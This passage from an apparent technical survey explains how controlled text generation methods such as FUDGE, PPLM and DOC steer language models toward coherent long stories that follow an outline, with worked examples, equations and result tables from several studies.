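Choosing a fitting passage is easier than detecting a distant contradiction. A passage that belongs in a scene usually shares its people, place and subject with the text around it, so clues appear throughout the 256 tokens. The classifiers need to compare the passage only with the text just before it and a line of the outline. Small mistakes, such as choosing the second-best draft of ten, also do little harm.

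A single word can contradict a statement anywhere in the story, even when the rest of the passage fits perfectly. Sarah's lottery win comes roughly a thousand words after the last mention of her inheritance. It follows a scene in which the newly rich Sarah has a drink and cries, and it leads naturally to the guilt that the outline calls for. A classifier that rewards fit is therefore unlikely to reject it. The training examples would not have trained the classifier to do so either, because a randomly swapped continuation usually gets the events and the scene wrong, not just one fact.

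Later tests support the view that comparing isolated sentences is the wrong approach, since two sentences that seem to conflict in isolation can make sense in context. Ahuja and colleagues repeated the comparison of every sentence pair, using a stronger entailment model on stories with and without a planted contradiction. This method correctly classified 53% of short stories and 48% of stories between 1,200 and 4,000 words, while guessing would score about 50% on either set. Language models from 2025 or earlier did better when they read the whole story, but the best result fell from 76% on the short stories to 61% on the longer ones.

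More capable models have since made it worthwhile to keep a record of the story. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 20,000-word stories while recording each character's situation, important past events and unresolved plot threads. The model could also search, reread and correct earlier chapters, but the system did not use reranking. Another model, acting as judge, found 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the tools for looking back. In a separate check, the judge's ability to find planted contradictions did not decline over 100,000 words of preceding text. Contradictions between distant passages therefore seem easier to detect than they were for Re3, at least when they are explicit, but the stories still contained many errors.

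## FUDGE (2021): changing the probability of each next token

Reranking could not supply the planned event when none of Re3's ten drafts contained it. Steering can make the words that lead to such an event more probable. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) does this with a rule derived from Bayes' theorem. It needs only the base model's next-token probabilities and a small discriminator.

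### The rule and where it comes from

Suppose that x₁:ᵢ₋₁ is the prefix, xᵢ is a candidate for the next token, and a means that the finished text has the desired attribute. The base model supplies P(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁). Steering needs the probability of the same token among only those texts that end up with the attribute. By Bayes' theorem, this is

P(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁, a) = P(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁:ᵢ) / P(a | x₁:ᵢ₋₁)

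The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can drop it and rescale the results:

P(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁:ᵢ)

This is the general steering formula with a control strength of 1, and the discriminator estimates the last factor.

In the ferrywoman's story, the current has just swept away an oar, and the next sentence begins with "Ilse". The base model proposes three candidates for the next word. The discriminator gives "dived" a low score for coherence because Ilse cannot swim. It gives the highest score to "tugged", which leads to the rope around her waist.

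| Next word | Base probability | Predicted chance of a coherent story | New probability | New probability with the prediction squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dived | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| reached | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| tugged | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Multiplying the first two columns of figures gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.09. These add up to 0.39, and dividing each by 0.39 gives the new probabilities. The sum is also the denominator that the decoder dropped. It is the probability that the base model would write a coherent story from this point without steering.

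With a perfect discriminator, the rule would have the same effect as rejection sampling, in which the base model writes draft after draft and only the coherent ones are kept. Yang and Klein note that rejection sampling works in principle but can be very inefficient. If one draft in a thousand were coherent, it would take a thousand drafts on average to get one.

Squaring the prediction corresponds to a control strength of 2. It makes "dived" much rarer, but the result no longer matches the coherent stories that the base model would write. Among those stories, 23% continue with "tugged". Squaring raises that share to 38% because it counts the discriminator's prediction twice, as if a second, independent discriminator had given the same prediction. The steered text therefore favours safe words more than coherence requires. Yang and Klein mention that users could adjust the strength this way,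 but decided against it because it departs from Bayes' theorem. A real discriminator makes errors, though, so a strength of 1 is not necessarily the best setting.

### Predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein train the discriminator on every prefix of each text, and give each prefix the label of the full text. A 20-token sentence labelled "formal" yields 20 examples labelled "formal", the shortest of which is a single token. Such a short prefix also begins many informal sentences, so the discriminator's best prediction is the proportion of texts with this beginning that turn out to be formal, which is the probability the rule uses.

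A discriminator trained only to judge whether a text already has the attribute would steer generation differently from FUDGE's, which predicts whether the finished text will have it. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the system had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable of a line of verse. After seven syllables, it could have written "clear" next. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable: "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." A story coherence discriminator might likewise have to allow a strange event in the first paragraph because stories that begin this way often explain it later.

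The discriminator's prediction also depends on what writes the rest of the text. For the verse test, Yang and Klein trained their discriminators on ten million passages generated by the base model, GPT-2 Medium, so the discriminators learned how GPT-2's sentences tend to continue. A discriminator trained on novels would learn how novelists continue, and might assign too high a probability of success to a complicated opening that a novelist could resolve but the base model could not.

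Applying the rule exactly would require scoring every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 at each step. FUDGE scores only the 200 that the base model considers most likely. On a topic-control test, considering 100 tokens gave a success score of 0.54, 200 gave 0.59 and 400 gave 0.61, so the cutoff lowers the score only slightly. *Learning to Write* considered only ten words for each partial text. Even with 200, a story of 5,000 tokens requires a million scores. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes a design that avoids this computation by giving the language model a second output layer, which estimates the attribute for every token in the vocabulary at once.

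### Couplets, topics and translations

The verse test used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of each, the system had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first, and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separate discriminator for each requirement and multiplied their probabilities. A program checked the results.

| System | Correct couplets | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
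|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM, an earlier steering method | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, although its training passages contained essentially no correct couplets. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was clearly worse than the base model's. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent writing, but Shakespeare's results show that both perplexity and the grammaticality measure give worse scores to unfamiliar verse. The checking program also rejected his looser rhymes. Still, FUDGE probably did lose some fluency, because the strict requirements forced it to use words to which GPT-2 assigned low probabilities.

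In the topic test, the systems wrote 80-token passages about subjects such as space, politics and religion, each represented by a list of words. FUDGE's discriminator predicted whether a listed word would appear later in the passage. Mechanical Turk workers marked 74% of FUDGE's passages and 45% of PPLM's as on topic, and rated FUDGE slightly higher for fluency. A cruder method that raised the probability of the listed words often just repeated them, and workers rated its fluency only 2.5 out of 5.

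This test's strength setting was the number of listed words the system aimed to include. Raising it from four to eight increased the success score from 0.59 to 0.76, but also increased perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5. In the last test, FUDGE made English translations of informal Spanish conversations somewhat more formal without making them less accurate.

None of these tasks tested story coherence. The closest was topic control, which resembles relevance. Metre and rhyme are much easier to label than coherence because a program can check them in millions of texts. *DOC* (2022) later adapted FUDGE to make stories follow an outline.

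### PPLM: steering from inside the model

PPLM, the method that completed no couplets, does not multiply probabilities. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 by altering the numbers it stores while it reads. For every token in the prefix, GPT-2 keeps a set of intermediate results, which it uses to calculate the probabilities of later tokens. Before each new token, PPLM does the following:

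1. A small attribute model estimates how well the text fits the desired attribute.
2. The system works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the stored numbers that would raise this estimate fastest, and moves them a short distance in that direction. It usually repeats this three to ten times.
3. GPT-2 recalculates its next-token probabilities from the altered numbers, and the system samples a token.

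If H stands for the stored numbers and ΔH for the change, each move is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

where α sets the size of the move, ∇ is the gradient and γ controls how much the system evens out large and small gradients.

PPLM's changes alone would soon make the text unnatural, so it also penalises next-token probabilities that move far from the original ones, then blends the two sets of probabilities before sampling. It accounts only for the next token's effect on the attribute, whereas FUDGE predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. PPLM also needs access to the model's internals, and it is slow. Yang and Klein report that PPLM took a few hours to write the 420 topic passages, while FUDGE took 15 minutes.

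The couplet result does not prove that gradients are ineffective, because Yang and Klein found that PPLM's attribute models were very poor at predicting metre and rhyme. These models read GPT-2's last layer instead of the text, and Yang and Klein suspect that this layer does not hold the information in an accessible form.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested steering and reranking separately and together. The table shows the percentage of passages that human judges found to have the right topic or sentiment, and the fluency ratings from the sentiment test.

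| Method | Right topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from GPT-2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

Reranking hardly helped with topics, since GPT-2 rarely wrote about the chosen topic by chance. Positive and negative passages are more common, so for sentiment, reranking worked as well as steering and did not reduce fluency. Combining reranking with steering gave the best control in each test.

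These early results need some caution. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested PPLM and 11 other systems, but not FUDGE, on the same prompts with several classifiers, and most did worse than their developers had reported. PPLM produced the right sentiment 73.8% of the time and the right topic 72.1%. Llama 2 70B Chat, a much larger model from 2023 that received only an instruction, scored 90.7% for sentiment but 55.6% for topic. So by 2023, instructions had replaced some uses of steering, but not all.

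### Steering the structure of news articles

Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, applied both methods to the role each sentence plays in a news article, which is closer to plot. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on news received a headline and a list of labels, such as "main event", "previous event", "evaluation" and "expectation", taken from a real article. It had to write one sentence for each label.

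The discriminator predicted the labels from the text. One version considered only the current sentence's label, another also considered the labels of earlier sentences, and a third considered later ones too. After each sentence, an optional editing step replaced some words to make the label more recognisable. Two annotators with journalism experience judged the articles without knowing which system had written them.

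| System | Correct labels, unedited | Correct labels, edited | Logical flow, unedited | Logical flow, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with only the headline | 20.0% | 64.4% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 trained to follow labels in its prompt | 46.7% | 64.4% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| PPLM-style steering, all labels | 55.6% | 68.9% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| FUDGE-style steering, current label | 44.4% | 64.4% | 3.6 | 4.1 |
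| FUDGE-style steering, current and earlier labels | 64.4% | 88.9% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| FUDGE-style steering, all labels | 66.7% | 68.9% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Human journalists | 93.3% | 95.6% | 4.9 | 4.7 |

FUDGE-style steering made the articles follow the intended structure much more closely, especially when the discriminator took other sentences' labels into account. The best result, 88.9%, was close to that of the human articles, but it depended on the editor, which by itself raised unsteered GPT-2 from 20.0% to 64.4%.

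Unsteered GPT-2 had the best logical flow of any machine system, at 4.7 out of 5. Spangher and colleagues suggest this was because it had no structure to follow and could write whatever seemed to come next. Putting the right kind of sentence in each position therefore doesn't necessarily make the sentences fit together better. In their printed example, the headline is about a Belarusian food retailer selling shares abroad, but the article opens with a Finnish company and then turns to intellectual property law, even though most of its sentences are of the requested kinds.

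The test used only ten articles, so small differences between the systems mean little. The discriminator was also fairly weak, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed labels and false ones) of about 0.61 out of 1, averaged equally over the label types. Spangher and colleagues think it still worked because steering only requires comparing how well several tokens suit the label. They suspect its weakness hurt the PPLM-style version more.

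### Which kind of discriminator to use

A steering discriminator processes a slightly longer text at every step, so its design strongly affects how much computation decoding takes. In *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?*, Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues (2022) compared three designs built from the same language model, BERT.

A bidirectional discriminator lets every token influence the representation of every other token. This usually gives the most accurate judgement, but adding one token changes all the earlier representations, so the model has to recompute them. In a left-to-right discriminator, each token's representation depends only on the text before it, so the model can store and reuse earlier work. To process the t-th token, each attention layer calculates about t² relationships in the bidirectional design (a million when t is 1,000) but only t in the left-to-right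 one (a thousand).

A generative discriminator works backwards. It is a language model that can write text of each class, for example positive and negative reviews, and it uses Bayes' theorem to infer the class from how probable the text is under each:

P(class | text) ∝ P(text | class)

This assumes the classes are equally common to begin with. A language model gives probabilities for every possible next token at once, so one run per class scores the whole vocabulary. The other two designs need a separate run for every candidate token.

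Chaffin and colleagues first had the discriminators classify unfinished texts. All three started at chance, improved quickly as the text grew longer, then levelled off with only small differences between them. They then used each discriminator in a tree search, which explores several possible continuations before committing to a token, and used another classifier to measure how often the generated text belonged to the intended class.

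| Discriminator | Amazon reviews, right sentiment | News, right topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Bidirectional | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Left-to-right | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Left-to-right, twice as much search | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Generative | 84.4% | 91.8% |

The left-to-right discriminator was almost as accurate as the bidirectional one, and needed less computation even with twice as much search. The generative one did worse than expected from its classification accuracy. Chaffin and colleagues think this is because it gave the right class a lower probability, which made its scores less useful for choosing between continuations. It also lost its speed advantage, because the tree search explored a few continuations deeply instead of comparing many next tokens. FUDGE compares 200 tokens at every step, so a generative discriminator could save it much more time.

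Left-to-right discriminators need much less computation for long stories. The accuracy figures are harder to apply to stories, because a few words can reveal a review's sentiment, while recognising a contradiction may require a sentence from many pages back.

### Newer models and methods

FUDGE also works with much larger base models. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used it to make Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about 200 times the size of GPT-2 Medium, speak Japanese simply enough for beginners. In a test with only six learners, they found 39.4% of the model's replies comprehensible with only a prompt, and 83.3% with FUDGE. In simulated conversations, 15.7% of the words were above the learner's level with the basic prompt, 14.7% when the system chose the best of five replies, and 13.3% with FUDGE at the strength used in the human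 test.

Jin and colleagues set that strength so that the discriminator's scores counted four times as much as the base model's. This weighting is far from the Bayesian rule, but it raised perplexity only slightly, perhaps because the system considered only the 50 most likely tokens. Fluency fell sharply at higher settings. Difficulty is better suited to token-by-token steering than coherence is, because it depends largely on individual words.

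More recent research often describes the discriminator as a value function, a term from reinforcement learning. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines the value of a prefix as the reward that the finished text will receive on average:

V(prefix) = E[ R(finished text) | prefix ]

If R is 1 for a coherent story and 0 for an incoherent one, V equals the probability of coherence that FUDGE's discriminator estimates. The same paper reports that such predictions become much more robust when the model is also given other attempts at the same prompt and their rewards.

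A model that scores finished texts accurately may be useless for this purpose. Reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score complete responses, normally learn only from the score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether they could identify the better of two responses from only the first half of each. A reward model based on Qwen3 32B was right 60.1% of the time, and several smaller ones were close to the 50% expected by chance. Nikulkov then trained the models to predict the final score at every token, much as Yang and Klein had used every prefix. The 32B model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose to 88.9%, while its accuracy on complete ones stayed at about 93.5%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 63.5% on half-finished responses, so a steering discriminator may need to be fairly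 large, which would increase the computation per token.

Predicting the finished text is difficult because the exact answer is a sum over every possible continuation:

P(a | prefix) = Σ P(future | prefix) × P(a | prefix, future)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible continuations just two tokens long. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, made the sum over possible continuations manageable by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the base model. Their system can calculate the sum exactly for this imitation, adding only about 10% to the generation time. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) also steers generation by looking ahead at possible continuations.

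The calculation works only with a very simple classifier, which gives each token a weight and multiplies the weights together. This is adequate for avoiding toxic language, and Weng and colleagues report better results than FUDGE on that task. But the product is the same whatever order the tokens are in, so this kind of classifier could not recognise a coherent plot. It would give "Ilse rescued the doctor" and "the doctor rescued Ilse" the same score.

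Other recent systems also steer tokens but calculate or apply the reward differently. *SyRuP* (2026) adds a learned reward to the scores of tokens that are already plausible under the base model, so that the model follows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Recent work also uses gradients, as PPLM did, to steer diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) made this steering up to 4.4 times faster by reusing one gradient calculation for several tokens. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined the base model's probabilities with rewards for unfinished texts and improved three 7-billion-parameter models on programming and mathematics.

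Scoring finished texts avoids the problem of judging prefixes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, start with the best of four complete responses, cut it at a random point and have the base model rewrite everything after the cut. Their system always accepts a rewrite with a higher reward and sometimes accepts a lower one. Over many rounds, this moves the responses towards the distribution

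π(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × exp( β S(x, y) )

where S is the reward for the complete response and β is the control strength. If S is the logarithm of a coherence probability, setting β to 2 squares that probability once for the whole text. Unlike squaring at every token, this gives each finished text a clearly defined weight. The method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, from 8.8 to 44.5 on a test of following instructions. It is closer to reranking than to steering, since the next-token probabilities stay the same, and a cut early in a long story would mean writing almost all of it again.

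## DOC (2022): steering long stories along a detailed outline

In *DOC* (Detailed Outline Control), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) extended FUDGE's steering from short passages to stories averaging about 3,500 words. The same researchers had built Re3 earlier that year, and they designed DOC to correct two of its weaknesses. Re3's three-point plans left most of the plot to the base model, and its stories often omitted parts of even these short plans.

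DOC's outliner expands the plan into many smaller events, and a discriminator steers the base model toward each event in turn. This steering matters more with a longer outline because the base model has more events to miss.

### From three points to a tree

The outliner starts with a short outline like Re3's. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, divides each point into smaller events, then divides those events again. The main experiments used outlines with three levels, and most events had two or three parts. The system writes the story one lowest-level event, or leaf, at a time.

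In one premise, a young woman determined never to marry meets a man who seems perfect for her. The last point of the outline says that his former girlfriend returns and the young woman, Jenna, decides she is better off alone. The outliner divided it into four events:

- Jenna overhears a conversation between Brian and his former girlfriend, Teresa.
- She confronts him, and he admits that he still has feelings for Teresa.
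- She breaks up with him.
- She decides that being alone is better than being with someone who doesn't truly love her.

InstructGPT writes ten candidates for each new event. Its prompt includes both earlier and later parts of the outline, so that the new event can lead into what follows. Rules then discard candidates that are badly formed or repeat other parts of the outline. If the event is the first part of a larger one, the system keeps the candidate closest in meaning to the larger event. For the other parts, a classifier estimates whether each candidate is in the right place, and the system keeps the best one.

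To train this classifier, the researchers had InstructGPT write 1,000 stories of two or three paragraphs, which resembled outlines because they summarised events instead of dramatising them. They made negative examples by moving one sentence to another position, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the model used in Aristotelian rescoring, to detect the misplaced sentence. The characters in these stories have names instead of numbers, which removes one possible clue to the shuffling in the 2020 plots. Other clues may remain, such as a "she" that now comes before the woman's name.

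Outlines made without the rules and the ranking had obvious faults. In one, a young witch discovers her powers, learns to cast spells, and then discovers her powers again. In another, two friends renovate a building, run a successful bakery in it, and then renovate it again. Yang and colleagues noticed similar problems in other outlines but did not count them. They removed the rules and the ranking together, so these examples do not show how much the ordering classifier contributed.

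The outliner also records where each leaf's event takes place and who is present. Whenever a character appears, the outliner tries to infer a new fact about them from the event and adds it to their description in later prompts.

### Passages that start well and then stray

DOC's base model is OPT-175B, which Meta had made available to researchers. GPT-3 was impractical because it ran behind an API, so the system would have had to resend the whole prompt after each steered token and wait for GPT-3 to reprocess it. With OPT-175B, the system could store the results of that processing and reuse them.

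The discriminator is a fine-tuned OPT-350m, a language model one five-hundredth the size of the base model. Given an outline item and the beginning of a passage, it estimates the probability that the passage matches the item. DOC raises this estimate to an adjustable power, called the control strength, and uses the result in FUDGE's rule.

DOC's discriminator accepts any short description in ordinary language, so the same discriminator works for every item in every outline, unlike FUDGE's formality discriminator, which could detect only formality.

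As they had for Re3's relevance classifier, the researchers trained DOC's classifier on WritingPrompts passages, with machine-written summaries in place of outline items. For negative examples, they paired a passage with a summary from elsewhere in the same story. These are hard negatives because the passage and the wrong summary often share characters and a setting.

In this training data, however, each passage matched its summary either throughout or not at all. A discriminator could therefore classify a passage from its opening and ignore the rest. Yang and colleagues found that the discriminator gave high scores to any roughly matching passage, so longer passages started well but soon strayed off topic.

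High scores are a problem because steering depends on differences between the scores of candidate tokens. Suppose the outline item is "Ilse rows the doctor across the river", and the passage has already described her rowing. If the discriminator gives 0.97 to a word that continues the crossing and 0.96 to one that begins a new subject, multiplying the base model's probabilities by these scores hardly changes how likely one word is relative to the other.

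The solution was to train the discriminator on passages that go wrong partway through. The researchers cut a passage at the end of a sentence and replaced the rest with text from another passage in the same story, starting at the beginning of a sentence. A spliced version of the ferrywoman's story might read:

> Ilse pushed off from the bank and pulled hard against the current. The doctor held the blue curtains up to the window and asked for four yards.

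Both sentences are fluent, and the doctor belongs in the story, so the discriminator has to detect that the second sentence no longer describes the crossing. Any prefix that continues past the join is a negative example. FUDGE gives every prefix the label of the full text, which would have marked the good opening as negative too.

The researchers also made the opposite kind of splice, in which a passage begins off topic and then returns to its summary, and used it as a positive example. This teaches the discriminator to reward a return to the subject. Otherwise, it might give every candidate token a low score once a passage had strayed, which would not help in choosing between them.

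The researchers did not test DOC without the splices, so there are no figures for how much the splices helped. The splices teach the discriminator only to judge whether a passage is relevant to the current outline item. Because it compares the passage with one short description, it cannot detect a contradiction with an earlier chapter.

### Raising the control strength

DOC writes the passage for each leaf in steps of 64 tokens:

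1. The system builds a prompt from the outline, the character descriptions, a summary of earlier events and the most recent text.
2. The base model writes eight versions of the next 64 tokens, steered at the current control strength.
3. Re3's relevance and coherence classifiers score the versions, and the system keeps the best one.
4. The system raises the control strength and repeats the process. It moves to the next leaf once the score is high enough and another step fails to improve it, or after eight steps.

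DOC therefore combines steering with reranking. The stopping threshold is a combined log probability of −0.5, so the two classifiers' probabilities multiply to about 0.61 at the threshold.

The control strength starts at 0 for each leaf, so the first 64 tokens are unsteered. It then rises by 3 at each step to a maximum of 10. Since the strength is an exponent, a small difference between the discriminator's scores soon has a large effect. The last column shows how much steering favours a token scoring 0.6 over one scoring 0.5.

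| Step | Control strength | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 5 to 8 | 10 | 6.2 |

Weak steering may let the story leave the outline, but strong steering can make the text narrow and repetitive. With a gradual increase in strength, the base model is steered only lightly when it follows the outline by itself and more strongly when it doesn't. The discriminator also steers toward a change of setting, at half the strength used for the event, and toward the arrival of a new character, at a fifth of the event's strength.

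Steering also made it safer to show the base model future events. When the researchers included them in Re3's prompts, the model tended to write them too early. DOC's prompt includes the next leaf of the outline, but the discriminator steers the text toward the current one.

The discriminator scores only the base model's 100 most likely tokens at each step, but eight 64-token versions can still require 51,200 scores for the event alone. DOC took two to three times as long as Re3 with the same base model, though Yang and colleagues attributed most of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

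### DOC against Re3

For the main comparison, the researchers gave Re3 the same base model, setting, characters and top-level outline as DOC. They also adjusted Re3 to write stories of similar length, and the two systems' stories averaged 3,810 and 3,875 words. A simpler baseline used OPT-175B alone, with the premise and the current top-level outline point always in its prompt.

Annotators compared passages from 20 stories. Each passage was 1,000 to 1,500 words long and covered one top-level point of the outline. Three people judged each pair, choosing from the same answers as in the Re3 study. The researchers hired them through Surge AI because they had found its workers more reliable than those on Mechanical Turk.

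| Compared with DOC | Coherent: other system | Coherent: DOC | Relevant: other system | Relevant: DOC | Interesting: other system | Interesting: DOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 | 45.1% | 67.6% | 37.1% | 65.3% | 39.4% | 60.1% |
| OPT-175B alone | 38.0% | 80.8% | 25.4% | 78.9% | 25.4% | 69.5% |

DOC's lead over Re3 was statistically significant on all three questions. DOC's scores differ between the two rows because, as in the Re3 study, they depend on the system it was compared with.

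The annotators were told to skim both passages, ideally in 30 seconds to a minute, although a pair could contain 3,000 words. They still agreed more than the annotators in the Re3 study, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 for coherence and 0.24 for relevance. They also judged plot on about a third of a story at a time, so they could prefer a passage that did not fit the rest.

DOC differs from Re3 in much more than steering. It has a more detailed outline, tracks settings and character development, varies the length of its passages, and includes the next event in the prompt. Any of these could have contributed to the 22.5-point gain in coherence.

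### What steering contributed

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each main part by comparing the full system with one version without steering and another with only the top-level outline. These tests used ten stories.

| Part removed | Coherent: reduced system | Coherent: full system | Relevant: reduced system | Relevant: full system | Interesting: reduced system | Interesting: full system |
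|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 62.7% | 70.6% | 52.0% | 73.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Detailed outline | 61.8% | 73.5% | 41.2% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 66.7% |

Steering kept stories closer to the outline. It raised relevance by 21.5 points, a significant difference. The version without steering also had the detailed outline in its prompt and reranked eight drafts at each step, so this gain was in addition to any from prompting and reranking.

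The difference in coherence was 7.9 points and not significant. The percentages are consistent with 102 votes per question, which would mean the full system received eight more votes than the reduced one. Ten stories are too few to establish or rule out a real improvement of this size, so the headline gain over Re3 cannot be credited to steering alone.

The detailed outline made a larger difference to coherence, 11.7 points, but this was not significant either. The system without it also wrote passages of a fixed length and steered at a fixed strength, so the outline was not the only difference. Story length complicates the comparison without steering. Those stories averaged 4,190 words, compared with 3,527 for the full system, because weaker relevance made the system slower to move on to the next leaf.

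In a second test, one annotator per leaf checked whether the leaf's event happened in the corresponding passage or in the ones just before and after it. The event was present for 37.8% of leaves without steering and 58.5% with it, a significant improvement. Even with steering, about four in ten planned events were missing or incomplete. In a sample question from this test, the event is "Aimee and Kyle say goodbye", but the passage is a long conversation about friendship and loneliness in which neither of them leaves.

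Yang and colleagues suggest that events were missing because some leaves were vague or did not fit the story at that point, and because the steering may have been too weak to make the base model write the others. The stopping rule made these failures more noticeable. When a passage failed to match its leaf, the system kept writing, so the passages that did not follow the outline tended to be the longest.

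### The cost of stronger steering

When the researchers raised the control strength to reduce missing events, the text became more repetitive and narrowly focused. They observed this informally and did not report figures for each setting, but it is consistent with the steering rule. At a strength of 10, the discriminator's estimate counts ten times, so words that closely match the outline item gain a large advantage. Once the text has described the event, describing it again may be the easiest way to keep the score high.

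Steering at the strengths DOC used may already have made the stories less interesting. Annotators found 50.0% of passages interesting with steering and 58.8% without it, though this difference was not significant. DOC's lead over Re3 in interest therefore probably came from its more eventful outlines.

DOC also did better in a separate experiment with 20 writers. Each wrote a premise and spent up to 15 minutes editing the plan for each system, then compared the resulting stories. The writers judged DOC's passages closer to what they had intended in 80.0% of answers, compared with 17.3% for Re3's, and 75% of them would choose DOC for another story if quality mattered. But one writer enjoyed Re3's prose more and complained that DOC's dialogue sometimes became repetitive, as when the characters discussed who was faster. Another thought Re3's story might have been more entertaining to someone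 who had not seen the outline.

### Errors the outline did not prevent

Yang and colleagues did not design DOC to improve factual consistency, and its stories still contained wrong names, changes of gender and other contradictions. The researchers printed the first five stories from the main experiment rather than choosing the best. In the first, a young journalist called Shannon learns about the inner city from a teenager called Gary. Gary tells her that his parents moved back to Ireland when he was 10 or 11, but the narrator then says that they died when he was 8. Soon afterwards, Gary explains why he never told them about the bullying that made him leave school at about 16. In the story's plan, his mother is alive and owns a local business.

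The leaf for the first two statements specifies only that Shannon learns about the realities of life in the inner city from Gary. All three accounts of his parents fit that description, so steering the base model toward the leaf doesn't favor the consistent one. A higher control strength would not help, because the discriminator doesn't compare the accounts with one another.

Some errors began in the outline. In the outline, Shannon applies for a job at a news station, but her first major assignment is in a newspaper's newsroom. In the story, she works at a newspaper and expects her report to lead the six o'clock news. The outline also has Shannon and Gary meet, become friends, and later meet again, a repetition that both the rules and the ordering classifier missed. Following an outline more closely would only reproduce such mistakes.

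Yang's 2023 thesis describes work then under way on checking facts in the outline itself. The method divides each event into simple statements and records whether each one holds before the event, after it, or throughout the story. A character could then change jobs without being wrongly flagged as inconsistent, a problem that Re3's editing stage had not solved.

### Later versions without the steering

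Several follow-ups improved the outliner. DOC's lowest-level outline items varied widely in detail, so one might cover a brief meeting and the next several months. *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (2023) trained a model to judge which of two summaries is more concrete, then used it to expand the vaguest outline items first. Yang reports that human evaluators found the pacing of both outlines and stories significantly better, with no loss of coherence or interest.

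Planning was also slow, since one outline took hundreds or even thousands of calls to a language model. In *Long-form Story Generation and Evaluation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 13,000 generated plots. The fine-tuned model could write a plot of comparable quality more than ten times as fast.

The steering was harder to use with newer models because many of the strongest were available only through APIs. According to the instructions for DOC's code, reproduced in *doc story generation rwkv test1*, a modified copy of the project, anyone using GPT-3 has to turn the discriminator off and should expect "noticeably worse faithfulness" to the outline. In *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory*, Shi, Huang and Feng (2025) compared their own system with DOC running on GPT-3.5-turbo without the discriminator, so DOC's poor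 results in their test are not evidence about the steering.

*STORYTELLER* (2025) tested a simplified second version of DOC on GPT-4o, where token-by-token steering would have faced the same obstacle. GPT-4o also judged the stories, scoring DOC's at 49.7 for coherence and those GPT-4o wrote alone at 50.0. But DOC's stories averaged 7,323 words and GPT-4o's 1,076, so the outline may have helped the model write much longer stories without losing coherence.

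## Story scorers tested: shuffle tests, language-model judges and reward models

Re3 and DOC used trained classifiers to choose drafts, but their developers mostly judged the results by comparing finished stories. Those comparisons don't show whether the classifiers detected incoherence or only quirks of their training examples. Other researchers have tested scorers more directly, on texts with deliberately added errors or texts rated by people.

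### The shuffle test

In a shuffle test, a scorer receives a text and a copy with the sentences in random order, and has to identify the original. The test dates from 2008 and became the most common way to evaluate coherence models. Aristotelian rescoring used the same idea for training, but shuffled events rather than sentences. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021) argued that a high score on the test had come to mean little.

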